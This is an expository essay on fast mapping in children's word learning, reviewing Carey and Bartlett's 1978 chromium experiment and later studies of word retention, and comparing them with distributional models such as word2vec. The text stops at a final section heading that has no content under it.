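# Fast mapping in humans and machines: word learning from one exposure as a test of distributional semantics

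## Fast mapping, distributional models and the objection that connects them

People who hear the sentence "We found a cute, hairy wampimuk sleeping behind the tree" can guess that a wampimuk is an animal, perhaps even a mammal, although the word is invented. The computational linguists Lazaridou, Bruni and Baroni (2014), in *Is this a wampimuk?*, used the sentence to illustrate fast mapping, in which a learner forms a first, partial link between a new word and its meaning after hearing or reading the word once or a few times. The term comes from the developmental psychologists Carey and Bartlett (1978), who described in *Acquiring a Single New Word* how they used one unfamiliar color word with nursery-school children during the children's day.

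Fast mapping also matters to a dispute about distributional models, which represent a word's meaning by the contexts in which it occurs in a corpus, a large body of text. Some researchers have proposed these models as an account of how people learn words. But the models have usually needed many examples of a word to represent it well, and critics take this as evidence that people learn in some other way.

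### What there is to know about a word

Carey and Bartlett use "wolf" to illustrate what fully learning a word involves for a child who already knows some animal names. She must learn that "wolf" is an English word with that sound, that it is a common noun, how it relates to other words such as the broader "animal" and the narrower "Siberian wolf", and which creatures it refers to. If she used to call wolves "dogs", she must also reorganize her animal vocabulary, which may mean acquiring a new concept.

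By Carey and Bartlett's own definition, fast mapping supplies only a small fraction of a word's full meaning. They called the long process in which this partial meaning grows into full knowledge of the word extended mapping. Carey (2010) later wrote in *Beyond Fast Mapping* that nobody ever believed children typically get a complete entry from one or a few exposures. Her reasoning is partly arithmetic. Children master over 6,000 words by the age of six, so unless they can guess every meaning correctly on first hearing, they must be working out hundreds or thousands of words at any given time, and they need some way to keep a roughly correct meaning for each in the meantime.

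Carey first saw such a placeholder by accident. As a control condition in a study of "more" and "less", she had asked three-year-olds to make it so that there was "tiv" green water in a container. About six weeks later, the same children played a game of opposites, in which she said "up" and they said "down". When she ended the game with "tiv", most of them looked at her blankly, but about a quarter answered "more" or "less". Those children had apparently remembered the made-up word and grouped it with words for quantity. The observation is only suggestive, because most children did not respond this way and Carey had not designed the game as a test of memory.

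The slow part of word learning can take months. English-speaking children learn to recite the number words at around two, and they work out the meaning of "one" first. Carey reports that for the next six to eight months, a child asked for "two pennies" or "four pennies" grabs a handful. The handful always contains more than one, so she knows that "two" contrasts with "one", but she still does not know what "two" means, even though she has said it many times while counting. Number words are a hard case (Carey thinks they require the child to build new concepts), and a word like "spoon" should not take as long. But they make it difficult to describe children as learners who need only one exposure.

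### Quine's problem

Even the first guess at a word's meaning raises a puzzle. *Word and Object* (Quine, 1960) gives the standard version, in which a linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. "Rabbit" is the obvious translation, but "brief stage in the life of a rabbit" and "undetached part of a rabbit" fit the scene equally well. Pointing does not help, since anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts.

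Quine concluded from this that there is no fact of the matter about reference. As Williams (2008) summarizes the argument in *Gavagai again*, rival schemes of translation would leave much the same sentences true and the same ones false. To study word learning in children, we need only the milder problem of how a learner chooses among all the things that a new word could mean. The choice is hard because, as Snedeker, Brent and Gleitman (2001) point out, people say many different things in the same circumstances and the same thing in many different circumstances.

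The usual answer is that the learner brings a good deal to the scene. Carey describes a 1957 experiment in which the psychologist Roger Brown showed children an actor using a strange tool to do a strange thing to a strange substance. Children who heard "this is a seb" took "seb" to mean the tool, those who heard "this is some seb" took it to mean the substance, and those who heard "this is sebbing" took it to mean the action. All of them saw the same scene, so the difference came from the grammar.

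Children also use their beliefs about the world to interpret new words. In a 1974 study by Katz, Baker and Macnamara, children who heard "Dax" without an article took it as a personal name when it referred to a doll, but not when it referred to a box with ribbons. ("Dax" and "seb" are nonce words, which experimenters invent so that no learner can have met them before.) Later work added mutual exclusivity, the tendency to assume that a new word names something that has no name yet. Children can learn as much as they do from a single exposure because they already have these habits.

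### The distributional hypothesis

In *Distributional Structure*, Harris (1954) defined the distribution of a word as the sum of all its environments, meaning the other elements it occurs with and their positions. He observed that "difference of meaning correlates with difference of distribution". For example, "oculist" occurs in almost the same sentences as its synonym "eye-doctor". It also shares some sentences with "lawyer", but "lawyer" rarely appears in sentences about having one's eyes examined. The modern form of this claim, the distributional hypothesis, is that words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings.

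The slogan for the distributional hypothesis, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps", comes from the British linguist J. R. Firth. The major textbooks cite both Firth and Zellig Harris, but Brunila and LaViolette (2022) stress in *What company do words keep?* that the two held different theories. One difference bears directly on word learning. Harris wanted to describe a language purely by where its parts occur relative to one another. In Firth (1957), *A Synopsis of Linguistic Theory*, the context of an utterance also includes the participants, what they do, the objects around them and the effect of the words. Later models mostly used only neighboring words, which for Firth were one layer of meaning among several.

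Harris separated the question of whether a language has a distributional structure from the question of whether that structure exists in its speakers. He thought that only outside evidence, such as association tests or the new combinations that speakers produce, could answer the second question. Fast mapping experiments provide such evidence.

### From counts to word vectors

Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, begin with a method simple enough for pencil and paper. Find every place where a word occurs in the corpus. At each place, look at a window of, say, four words to the left and four to the right, and count the words in it. The resulting row of counts is a word vector: the list of numbers by which a model represents a word. A real vector of this sort has one position for every word in the vocabulary, often 10,000 to 50,000 of them, and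 most positions hold a zero. Here are three words with three of their positions, counted in Wikipedia:

| | pie | data | computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 442 | 8 | 2 |
| digital | 5 | 1,683 | 1,670 |
| information | 5 | 3,982 | 3,325 |

To compare two words, the usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| |w|)

The top of the fraction is the dot product, which multiplies the two numbers in each column and adds up the results. The bottom is the product of the two vectors' lengths, where a length is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Without this division, frequent words would look similar to everything because their counts are large. For vectors of counts, the cosine runs from 0 (no shared contexts) to 1 (the same contexts in the same proportions).

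For "cherry" and "information", the dot product is 442×5 + 8×3,982 + 2×3,325 = 40,716. The vector lengths are about 442 and 5,188, so the cosine is 0.018. For "digital" and "information", the dot product is 12,254,481 and the lengths are about 2,371 and 5,188, so the cosine is 0.996. The cosine for "cherry" and "digital" is also 0.018. The model therefore places "information" close to "digital" and far from "cherry" without using a definition of any of the words.

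The same arithmetic gives misleading results after one exposure. Jurafsky and Martin also print a single passage for each word and count three context words in it, "a", "computer" and "pie". "Cherry" gets the vector (1, 0, 1) and "information" gets (1, 1, 0). Their cosine is 1/(√2 × √2) = 0.5, only because "a" happened to occur near both words. Over a whole corpus, such coincidences average out. A vector for "wampimuk" from its one sentence would have eight ones (for "found", "a", "cute", "hairy", "sleeping", "behind", "the" and "tree") and thousands of zeros. A reader can see that "hairy" and "sleeping" are the clues, but the raw count gives them no more weight than "the".

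Later models predict instead of counting. Word2vec, a widely used program from 2013, gives every word a short vector of random numbers, typically a few hundred, and then works through the corpus. Each time "apricot" appears near "jam", the program moves the vector for "apricot" a little closer to the one for "jam" and a little further from those of a few words picked at random, such as "Tolstoy". Because the steps are small, the vector of a word that has appeared only once is still close to its random starting point.

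A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next word of a text from the words before it, and a large language model is one trained on a very large corpus. It descends from the models above because it also learns its representations of words from the contexts in which they occur. Contreras Kallens and Christiansen (2024), in *Distributional Semantics*, accordingly treat counting models and word2vec as important steps towards it.

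### The objection

Wang, Roller and Erk (2017), who build distributional models themselves, note in *Distributional Modeling on a Diet* that such models typically need "hundreds of instances" of a word to represent it well, while a person can often infer a passable meaning from one sentence. This looks damaging if the models are supposed to explain how people learn words, as Thomas Landauer and Susan Dumais suggested in 1997 for a model of their own. The objection is that people must be learning words in some other way.

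A separate objection, often raised alongside this one, is that a model that learns only from text relates words to other words and never to things. Lazaridou and colleagues imagine an agent with excellent word vectors that has to judge whether "There is a dog in the room" is true. It can tell that dogs are something like cats, but it has no way to know what a dog looks like. A model that learned every word from a single sentence would still have this problem, and adding visual input would not by itself reduce the number of exposures a model needs.

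The objection about the number of exposures combines several questions, one of which is what the learner ends up knowing. Wang and colleagues compare a "passable" approximation in humans with a "high-quality" representation in models. A reader who has learned only that a wampimuk is "some sort of animal" has a passable approximation but could not say how it differs from a squirrel. A fair comparison would hold both to one standard, either by asking the model for only a rough guess from one sentence or by testing the person for the kind of knowledge that, on Carey's account, comes from months or years of extended mapping.

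A reader who guesses a new word's meaning with the sentence still in view may have forgotten the word by the next morning. Picking out what a new word names on the spot (referent selection) is different from still knowing the link after a delay (retention). Testing a child straight after the exposure measures only referent selection, and Carey noted that very little research had gone back to children weeks later. Models differ in a similar way. Word2vec changes its stored numbers whenever it processes a word, whereas a large language model can use a new word explained in its prompt without any change to what it has stored.

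The learner's prior knowledge may matter most. An adult who reads a sentence about the wampimuk knows every other word in it, and knows that hairy things that sleep are usually mammals. Wang and colleagues call this kind of knowledge, accumulated across many concepts, overarching structure. Examples are that the things people cook are also things they eat, and that mammals tend to have four legs. When they had a model first learn such regularities from known words, it got better at inferring the properties of an unknown word from one exposure, though some contexts were far more informative than others. They say they draw no strong conclusion about human minds, but the result suggests that prior knowledge explains part of the gap between learning from one exposure and learning from hundreds. It also means that findings from adults reading sentences cannot simply be applied to children, since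 a three-year-old knows far fewer of the surrounding words and may learn much less from the same exposure.

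## The chromium experiment of 1978

Before 1978, researchers mostly studied word learning by counting the words children knew, keeping diaries, or testing whole families of words such as color and size terms. Carey and Bartlett saw that none of these methods showed how often a child had already heard a given word, or in what contexts, so they controlled the exposure themselves, using a word the children did not know.

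They also wanted the test to be hard. The child would hear the word only once, so casually that she would not realize she was supposed to learn anything, and nobody would test her for at least a week. They picked olive green, which few three-year-olds have a separate name for, and called it "chromium", ordinarily the name of a metal.

### The pilot

Fourteen three- and four-year-olds took part in the pilot, at an experimental preschool at Rockefeller University. While setting up for snacks, for example, the teacher would take a child aside, draw her attention to two trays that differed only in color, and say, "Bring me the chromium one. Not the red one, the chromium one." Carey later reported that every child brought the correct tray. This is weak evidence of learning because, as the 1978 paper points out, a child can ignore "chromium" and bring the tray that is not red. But some children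 tried to repeat the word, and most asked for confirmation ("You mean this one?"), so they had probably noticed that it was new.

A different adult tested the children in a different room a week or more later. The children went through three rounds of hearing the word and taking the tests over several months. Some came to treat "chromium" as another word for green or brown. Others seemed sure that olive had its own name but could not remember it. Many were still in one of these two states after four months, so Carey and Bartlett distinguished fast mapping from a second phase of word learning, extended mapping.

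Carey and Bartlett did not fully trust their pilot. The children had already taken part in a long study of color words by Bartlett, which might have made them unusually alert to color. In the comprehension test, olive was the only color on display without a familiar name, so a child could pick it by elimination. Most of the children also knew many color words already, so the pilot could not show whether vocabulary mattered.

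### The main experiment

The main experiment included 19 children aged three years to three years ten months. Carey and Bartlett had recruited them in pairs matched for age and sex, in which one child knew at least nine color words and the other knew four or fewer. They dropped a twentieth child, who was often absent. They first tested what each child called various colors, including olive. Seven to ten days later the child's teacher made the tray request once, and after another seven to ten days an experimenter tested the child. Ten weeks later the teacher made the request twice more, two days apart, and the experimenter repeated the tests after a further seven to ten days. Every test session also included six short tasks unrelated to color, so that the children would not guess the experiment's purpose.

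There were four tests:

- In the sorting test, the child put strips of colored paper into boxes of the same color. The colors were olive, green, brown, gray, maroon and red. A child who put olive strips in the green box did not yet separate the two colors reliably.
- In the naming test, the child saw olive among other colors and heard "What color is this?"
- In the comprehension test, the child looked at nine colors and had to point to the blue one, the chromium one and the yellow one. Maroon and purple were now in the display, so that olive would stand out less than in the pilot.
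- The hyponym test asked whether the child knew that "chromium" was a color word at all, even if she did not know which color. (A hyponym is a word for a narrower category, as "purple" is a hyponym of "color".) The experimenter asked whether purple was a color, whether cold was, whether chromium was, and whether "tearval", a nonce word, was. To get credit, a child had to accept "chromium", reject "tearval" and make at most one mistake on the other words.

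Control groups of children about the same age, who had never heard "chromium" from a teacher, took the sorting, naming and comprehension tests.

| | About a week after one exposure | About a week after the later exposures | Control children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose olive as "the chromium one" | 8 of 19 | 10 of 19 | 6 of 20 |
| Changed their name for olive | 33% | 67% | 27% |
| Judged "chromium" a color, among those who understood the test | 4 of 8 | 6 of 12 | no control group |
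| Made sorting errors involving olive | 17% (56% at the start) | 6% | 25% (33% at the start) |

The result that looks most like learning a meaning is comprehension after one exposure, but it is not statistically significant. Eight of the 19 children chose olive, and about six would have if they had guessed at the control children's rate. The controls could only guess, but 30% of them chose olive, compared with the 11% or so expected from random pointing at nine colors. Carey and Bartlett concluded that olive still looked odd among the others. Mutual exclusivity would have the same effect on a child who could name most of the other colors. Either way, a child who had forgotten everything about the tray could still pass the test.

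However, the experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. Six of the 20 controls chose olive, so at least 13 of the 19 children would have had to choose it for the difference to be significant at the 5% level on Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples. Even after the later exposures, and with slightly more generous scoring, the difference from the controls reached only p < .08.

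The hyponym test gives better evidence that the children learned something from a single exposure. Only eight children understood it the first time. Four of them said that "chromium" was a color and "tearval" was not, and the other four rejected both words. Nobody accepted "tearval" and rejected "chromium", although guessing should have produced that pattern about as often as the reverse. Four children is a small number, but they had heard the word from their teacher in one sentence, a week or more earlier. That sentence uses "chromium" where "red" could go, so the wording alone was enough to suggest a color term. A learner who relied only on distribution, in Harris's sense, could have inferred this without seeing the trays, but not which color the word named.

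On the naming test, the children did not differ from the controls after one exposure, but they differed significantly after the later exposures (p < .03). Some of their answers are more informative than the percentages. One child called olive "crum", and others said "I forgot" or "that's a hard one", which no child had said before hearing the word. Two of the 19 children gave such answers after one exposure, and five did after the later ones.

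Sorting improved sharply, but Carey and Bartlett called this result equivocal. The control children made fewer olive errors at first, so they had less room to improve, and the experimental group also got better at sorting other colors, probably through practice.

The second-round results are stronger throughout, but they do not show what a child learns from one exposure. By then the teacher had used the word on three occasions, and the experimenter had said it twice during the first round of tests ("is chromium a color?" and "show me the chromium one"), which Carey and Bartlett counted as five exposures in total.

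### What each child knew

The group figures don't show how much the children differed. Eight of the 19 showed no learning on any test, even by the end, and two more probably learned nothing. Of the other nine, one learned the word completely and eight had various kinds of partial or mistaken knowledge.

Two children had learned something about the color but perhaps nothing about the word. They said "I forgot" and "that's a hard one", as though olive had a name that they could not recall. Three others had learned something about the word. They said that "chromium" was a color, and by the end they all picked olive when asked for chromium, but they kept calling olive by its old name.

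Two children decided that "chromium" meant green. When the experimenter asked one of them whether chromium was a color, she answered, "I know, green." The other had seemed to learn the word fully after one exposure. This child called olive "crum", chose olive for "chromium" and said "chromium" was a color word. After the later exposures, the child called olive "green" and chose it for both "green" and "chromium". Perhaps the memory of the first exposure had faded over ten weeks and left only a rough idea of the color.

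The remaining two children knew both that "chromium" meant olive and that olive had its own name. One still could not produce the name, while the second could and also passed the other tests. Across the pilot and main experiment, Carey counted two of 34 children who had fully mapped the word by the end of testing.

This variety is the main evidence for extended mapping. Olive was not a separate category for most of these children at the start. Of all the children, controls included, 64% had a stable name for it, usually "green" or "brown". To learn "chromium", they had to add a word and also divide a region of color they had treated as one. Knowing that the word named a color was not enough for this, and three occasions were too few for almost everyone. Still, nearly all the children who learned anything knew more at the second round of tests than at the first. Carey and Bartlett took this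 to suggest that what a child keeps from the first encounter can last two months and support later learning, but they stated this conditionally because the new exposures may have produced most of the gain.

### How many color words a child needs first

Carey and Bartlett expected children with more color words to learn "chromium" more easily, and were surprised to find no difference. Four of the eight children who learned nothing had large color vocabularies and four had small ones. Among the nine learners, five had large vocabularies and four had small ones. Even among the four children who could name at most one color at the start, two learned that "chromium" was a color word and picked olive for it. Being older did not help either. (With 19 children, only a large effect would have shown up.)

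Carey and Bartlett compared their results with a dissertation that Rice had just completed at the University of Kansas. Rice found eleven children of about the same age who knew no color words and taught them to answer "red" when she pointed to a red object and asked what color it was. This took 85 trials on average, and "green" took another 52. Four of the children still could not tell the two apart after 1,000 trials over several weeks, and the rest needed 430 on average to learn to do so. Sandhofer and Smith cite a later figure from Rice's work of 1,080 trials for "red", "green" and "yellow" together. Carey and Bartlett concluded that one or two color words prepare a child for fast mapping as well as nine do, but that a child needs at least one.

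The chromium study and Rice's study measured different achievements, so the difference between one exposure and 85 trials doesn't show that prior knowledge makes learning 85 times faster. Rice kept going until a child reliably produced the right word. By that standard, only one of the 19 children in the chromium study had learned "chromium" by the end. Some of the gap therefore comes from the criterion, and the rest may well come from the fact that Rice's children had no experience of words that pick out a color and ignore the object.

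Thom and Sandhofer (2009), in *More is more*, tested the effect of vocabulary directly. They trained 25 children, about 20 months old, on two, four or six color words over eight sessions. Then they labeled an object with a new color word five times and asked the child to find the other object of that color among three. Children trained on six words chose correctly 50% of the time, compared with 33% for those trained on four and 25% for those trained on two. Chance was 33%, so only the six-word group had clearly learned how to extend a new color word. Yet the children did no better than chance when tested on the trained words themselves. Since they had kept little of the vocabulary, it was apparently practice at attending to color that helped them with a new word. Each group had only eight or nine children. The test came straight after the labeling, so it measured referent selection, not retention.

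Thom and Sandhofer proposed that vocabulary size also explains why Rice's children were so much slower, since the children in the 1978 study knew nine color words on average. But nearly half of the main 1978 sample knew four or fewer, and they learned as often as the others. The explanation fits the evidence better if the difference that matters is between knowing no color words and knowing a few.

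### How the study is usually retold

*Acquiring a Single New Word* is the standard citation for the claim that children learn words from one exposure, but summaries often overstate its results. According to *Fast mapping in lexical development*, Carey and Bartlett showed that three- and four-year-olds could learn the meaning of an unfamiliar word the first time they heard it. Thom and Sandhofer cite the fact that every child fetched the right tray as a sign that children are adept at learning words, but the children didn't need to know the word "chromium" to do this.

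Other retellings misdescribe the control group. O'Hanlon and Roberson, in *Learning in Context*, correctly report that about half the children learned something, but they describe the controls as children who heard "pass me the chromium tray" without any mention of red. If so, the two groups' similar scores would suggest that the contrast with "red" was unnecessary. But the controls had never heard "chromium" before the test, so the similar scores mean that the test could not separate learners from guessers.

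Even the researchers' own summaries lean positive. The 1978 paper concludes that half of the children learned something from a single experience with the word, but its count of nine learners combines both rounds of tests, and some of those children showed a clear pattern only in the second. In 2010 Carey wrote that all the children whose vocabulary had changed knew that "chromium" was a color word, but two of the nine learners could not do the hyponym test at all, so nobody can say whether they knew this.

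Swingley (2010), in *Fast Mapping and Slow Mapping in Children's Word Learning*, reexamined the data and reached a much less enthusiastic conclusion. Fewer than one in ten of the three-year-olds appeared to have linked "chromium" to olive green, and children who had heard the word were scarcely more likely than controls to pick the right color. On this reading, the important result for Carey and Bartlett was that a child could create an entry for a new word after very few exposures, keep it for days, and sometimes change how she divided up the colors as a result. This finding is real but fairly modest, since it concerns some of the children, a single word, and knowledge that mostly stopped short of the word's meaning. A distributional model that learned from one sentence only that "chromium" is probably a color would match what the more successful children knew a week after their single exposure.

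The study also does not show that children have a special mechanism for learning quickly. In the 1978 paper, "fast mapping" names a phase of word learning, distinguished from extended mapping by its time course. Researchers on adult memory have since treated it as a distinct process in the brain, but a review in *Current Directions in Psychological Science* argues that research on children does not support this. The four children who recognized "chromium" as a color word may have relied on ordinary memory and what they already knew about sentences with "red" in them.

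The experiment probably underestimated children's word learning in some respects. Color words are unusually hard, and children still make mistakes with them up to the age of six. The teacher's phrasing, which contrasted the new color of one tray with the color of another, was also not the most helpful kind. When O'Hanlon and Roberson taught three-year-olds "beige", "crimson" and "teal" over five weeks, the children learned faster and learned more if the speaker corrected the name they had been using ("It's not red, it's crimson") than if the speaker contrasted the new color with another one in view.

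Later researchers made the task easier. Swingley notes that they taught the words more explicitly, offered only two options, used mostly words for objects and simple actions, and tested children immediately or soon after the exposure. These changes suited the question of how a child works out what a speaker means, and two- and three-year-olds did very well. But the high scores come from tests of referent selection, while the idea that children retain the word comes from an experiment in which almost half of them learned nothing. Holland's thesis compared several kinds of words under one procedure and found that three- and four-year-olds still knew a new object name after a week but did no better than chance on a new color name.

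## Whether children remember a word after one exposure

The high scores in later research on fast mapping mostly come from a task that a child can solve by elimination. An experimenter sets out a ball, a cup and a plastic gadget that the child has never seen, and asks for "the cheem". Most two-year-olds hand over the gadget. This task tests referent selection but does not require children to remember the word afterwards, and the studies that went on to test retention have produced sharply conflicting results.

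### Choosing correctly without learning the word

The usual explanation of the child's choice is mutual exclusivity. The ball and the cup already have names, so the child rules them out and only the gadget is left. *The development of a word learning strategy* (Halberda, 2003) describes two rival accounts. In one, which is pragmatic, the child reasons that a speaker who wanted the ball would have said "ball". In the other, she expects new words to go with nameless things and does not need to reject the ball. *What does it take to learn a word?* (Samuelson and McMurray) points to an even simpler possibility, that toddlers look more at new objects even when nobody says anything.

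Horst, Scott and Pollard (2010) found some evidence that children match a new word to an object by ruling out the familiar ones. Two-year-olds took longer to choose as the number of familiar objects rose from two to four, and the extra time per object was roughly constant. A child who went straight to the object they had no name for would have no reason to slow down. This result does not distinguish mutual exclusivity from reasoning about the speaker, because in both cases the child considers and rejects the familiar objects.

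All of these accounts attribute the choice to something already present in the child before she heard "cheem". She could therefore forget the word completely and still pick the gadget from the same three objects an hour later. To find out whether she remembers the word, a researcher has to put the gadget among other objects that are just as unfamiliar to her. Even then, she may pick it only because an adult drew attention to it, so the strictest tests include objects that have received other new names.

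### Studies in which children remembered

Heibeck and Markman (1987), in *Word learning in children*, adapted the chromium procedure for two-, three- and four-year-olds and shortened the wait before testing to ten minutes. They asked a child to fetch one of two books, "the chartreuse one, not the red one", and did the same with unfamiliar words for shapes and textures. Later, 83% of the children who heard a shape word picked the right item, compared with 64% for color words and 36% for texture words. The texture result was no better than guessing. The two-year-olds did as well as the four-year-olds.

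Heibeck and Markman also tested whether the children had grasped what kind of word they had heard by asking them to finish sentences like "It isn't chartreuse because it's...". In the color group, 89% gave a color. Holland (2015) doubts in *Words and Facts* that this shows much, because the experimenter had talked about the color of the books ten minutes earlier and a color was the most likely answer anyway.

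How much a child seems to know also depends on whether she has to recognize the word or say it. Dollaghan (1985) taught children the word "koob" for a new object and tested them immediately. Only 45% of 31 children could produce at least two of its three sounds, although they had just heard it twice, once when the object was named and once in a comprehension test. Most later researchers have tested only comprehension.

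The best-known evidence for long retention comes from Markson and Bloom (1997), who tested 47 three-year-olds, 48 four-year-olds and 48 adults. For about 20 minutes, each participant played a game in which they measured unfamiliar objects with familiar ones, such as pennies. During the game the experimenter called one of the unfamiliar objects a "koba" three times ("Let's measure the koba") without drawing attention to the word. Participants then had to find the koba among all ten objects from the game, six of them unfamiliar, either immediately, a week later or a month later. Between 55% and 93% did so, depending on age and delay, compared with the 17% expected from guessing among the six unfamiliar objects. The scores did not drop significantly over the month.

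Markson and Bloom's participants had only one new word to learn. Spiegel and Halberda (2011), in *Rapid fast-mapping abilities in 2-year-olds*, gave 72 children aged two to three (averaging 30 months) six new words in a ten-minute session. The children heard each word once, in a request to point at one of two pictures, and the pictures disappeared three seconds later. In the final test, the children saw all six named objects and were asked for one of them, so they could not succeed just by remembering which object an adult had named. Twenty-eight children (39%) chose correctly, compared with about 12 expected by guessing. However, the wait was only 1.25 to 3.5 minutes, so the study does not show whether children would remember a word the next day.

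### Studies in which children forgot

In *Fast mapping but poor retention by 24-month-old infants*, Horst and Samuelson (2008) asked 16 two-year-olds to "get the cheem", "get the blicket" and so on, for eight new words. Each time, the children chose from two familiar objects and one new one, and they were excellent at picking the new one. After five minutes of play in another room, they were tested on the new words. They had to choose between the right object, an object that had been given a different new name, and one they had seen but nobody had named, and they did no better than chance.

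Eight words in one sitting is a lot, so Horst and Samuelson made the task easier. They gave 32 more children a single new word among sixteen requests, and another 20 children a single new word among only three requests. Neither group showed any retention. The last result is weak evidence by itself, because with 20 children and three options, at least 11 would have had to choose correctly to beat guessing at the 5% level on a one-sided test, so a modest amount of learning would have gone unnoticed. But other researchers have since found no sign of retention in 24 monolingual or 24 bilingual children of the same age (*The Role of Audiovisual Speech in Fast-Mapping and Novel Word Retention*, 2021).

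Bion, Borovsky and Fernald (2013), in *Fast mapping, slow learning*, tested the two abilities at three ages. They measured where the children looked instead of asking them to hand over objects. A child saw a new object beside a familiar one and heard a new name, four times for each of two words. Later in the same session, the child saw the two new objects side by side and heard one of the names. The table gives the share of looking time spent on the correct picture, where 50% is chance.

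| Age | Children | Familiar word | New word, beside a familiar object | New word, remembered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 22 | 66% | 52% | 49% |
| 24 months | 25 | 76% | 65% | 51% |
| 30 months | 20 | 82% | 68% | 59% |

At 24 months, the children reliably found the right object for a new word by elimination, but a few minutes later they showed no memory of the link. At 30 months they did remember it, though the result was barely significant (p = .049). The 18-month-olds could not yet reliably use elimination. Some children who did not seem to use it could already say hundreds of words, so elimination does not seem necessary for early word learning.

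Older learners forget too. In *Fast mapping across time*, Vlach and Sandhofer (2012) repeated the koba game with 54 three-year-olds and 54 adults, but named the object only once. Most of the children and nearly all the adults tested immediately found the koba. Others, tested after a week or a month, did significantly worse. Forgetting was fastest at first and then slowed, as it does for most things people memorize.

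### Why the results conflict

The studies differ in so many ways that no single factor can explain the conflict. The main results are these:

| Study | Age | New words | How the child met each word | Delay | Result (chance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markson and Bloom | 3 and 4 years, adults | 1 | Used three times in a game | Up to a month | 55–93% (17%) |
| Vlach and Sandhofer | 3 years, adults | 1 | Used once in a game | Up to a month | Significant forgetting |
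| Spiegel and Halberda | 2 to 3 years | 6 | Once, by elimination | 1–3.5 minutes | 39% (17%) |
| Horst and Samuelson | 2 years | 1 or 8 | By elimination | 5 minutes | No better than chance (33%) |
| Bion and colleagues | 2½ years | 2 | Four times, by elimination | Same session | 59% of looking time (50%) |

One difference is that the children in Spiegel and Halberda's study were on average six months older than those in Horst and Samuelson's, and Bion and colleagues began to see retention only at about the older group's age. But younger children can remember words under better conditions. In a 1998 study by Goodman, McDonough and Brown, children of 24 and 30 months heard sentences like "Mommy feeds the ferret" and had to find the ferret among four pictures, which they could do because they knew that people feed animals. They were taught six words this way, and the experimenter finished by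 pointing to each correct picture. A day later, 58% to 70% of their answers were right, against 25% by chance.

Pointing to an object and naming it outright seems to help the youngest children a great deal. Horst and Samuelson taught eight words to another 32 two-year-olds. After each request, they confirmed the choice for half the children ("Yes, that's the cheem"). For the other half, they held the object up, pointed to it and said, "Look, this is the cheem." Only the second group remembered any words after five minutes, and only the first four of the eight. Bion and colleagues similarly found that 18-month-olds who saw each new object alone while hearing its name later looked at the correct object 59% of the time, the same rate as 30-month-olds who had to work out the referent by elimination.

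Familiar objects probably compete for the child's attention while she hears the new word. In the experiment by Horst, Scott and Pollard, children remembered the words if two familiar objects had been present but not if there had been three or four, even though the experimenter named the new object outright afterwards. Kucker and Samuelson found in 2012 that two-year-olds who first played with the new objects for two minutes remembered the objects' names after five minutes. Hearing the new words for two minutes beforehand did not help.

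The choice of objects in the memory test can also inflate a score. When Jaswal and Markman tested three-year-olds two days after teaching them a word, the only wrong answer was an object the children had never seen, so a child could avoid it without remembering the word. Horst and Samuelson suspected that many earlier successes had similar explanations. Holland thinks this suspicion is unfair to the koba game. In that game, the children had handled all the objects for similar lengths of time, and a second object was also special because the experimenter had said something memorable about it. A child who remembered only that two objects were special would have mixed them up about half the time.

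It is harder to explain why Markson and Bloom found almost no forgetting and Vlach and Sandhofer found a lot. Markson and Bloom's participants heard the word three times instead of once, but repetition alone does not seem to be enough to prevent forgetting. Vlach and Sandhofer taught "koba" to another 162 three-year-olds. Some children heard that the object was special, some also heard the name six times, and some also had to say the word themselves. Only the last group showed no significant forgetting over a month. Holland suggests that Markson and Bloom's result may be fragile. In her own work, three- and four-year-olds remembered an object name well a week later, so how much children of this age remember from a few exposures must depend on details that nobody has fully identified.

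### Fast choosing and slow storing

The children in Horst and Samuelson's study were very good at choosing the object a new word referred to, but showed no memory of the words afterward. In *Word learning emerges from the interaction of online referent selection...*, McMurray, Horst and Samuelson (2012) therefore proposed that working out what a word refers to and learning the word are separate processes that run at different speeds. They built a computer model to show how the two could fit together.

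The model is a network of links of varying strength between words and objects. When it receives a word with several objects present, the possible pairings compete. Each gains support from the network's existing links and suppresses its rivals until one wins. The ball is already strongly linked to "ball", which makes it a poor candidate for "cheem", so the gadget wins even though its own link to "cheem" is weak. This competition takes only a moment. A slow learning process then slightly strengthens the link between "cheem" and the gadget, and slightly weakens the links between "cheem" and the ball or the cup.

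A simplified example with invented numbers shows why the child can choose correctly at once but fail five minutes later. Suppose that, before learning, "cheem" happens to have a link of 0.10 to the gadget and 0.11 to a whisk that the child has also never heard named. One encounter adds 0.01 to the link with the gadget. When the alternatives were a ball and a cup, she chose the gadget because she already knew names for the other two. When the alternative is the whisk, both links are 0.11, so they don't help her choose. If she meets the word and the gadget together another twenty times, the link reaches 0.31 and she can choose the gadget without ruling out the other objects.

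Kucker, McMurray and Samuelson (2015), in *Slowing Down Fast Mapping*, make the same distinction between using a word in the moment and building long-term knowledge of it. The two processes still affect each other, because existing links determine which candidate wins the competition, and the winner determines which link gets stronger. As this predicts, Bion and colleagues found that children who looked longer at the right object during the exposure remembered the word better (r = 0.46 across all ages), and the relation held after controlling for age and vocabulary. Likewise, in Spiegel and Halberda's study, 52% of the children who had pointed correctly when they first heard the test word remembered it, compared with 28% of those who had pointed wrongly or not at all. But the second group was still above chance, so referent selection in the moment is an imperfect guide to what a child has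 stored.

I think the weakest part of this account is the claim that storage is always slow.

 

In a study by Waxman and Booth (2000), four-year-olds heard once that an object was "called a koba", and every child tested a week later could still find it. The experimenter had first said that the object was special to her, and she asked for the koba once at the end of the lesson, which must have helped. Even so, the children learned the word in far fewer steps than the many small ones that the simplified example requires. The model could allow larger steps when a child is paying close attention, but its predictions would then be less definite. *Unlearning Incorrect Associations in Word Learning* (2025) also acknowledges that the broader idea that adults' knowledge of words grows out of gradual association remains controversial.

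If this account is roughly right, a two-year-old who picks the right object after one exposure is mostly using what she already knows, and her stored link between the word and the object may have changed as little as a word2vec vector does after one sentence. It would then be fairer to compare word2vec's slow learning with children's retention, which is often poor, than with their initial choice of object.

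### Facts, dogs and apes

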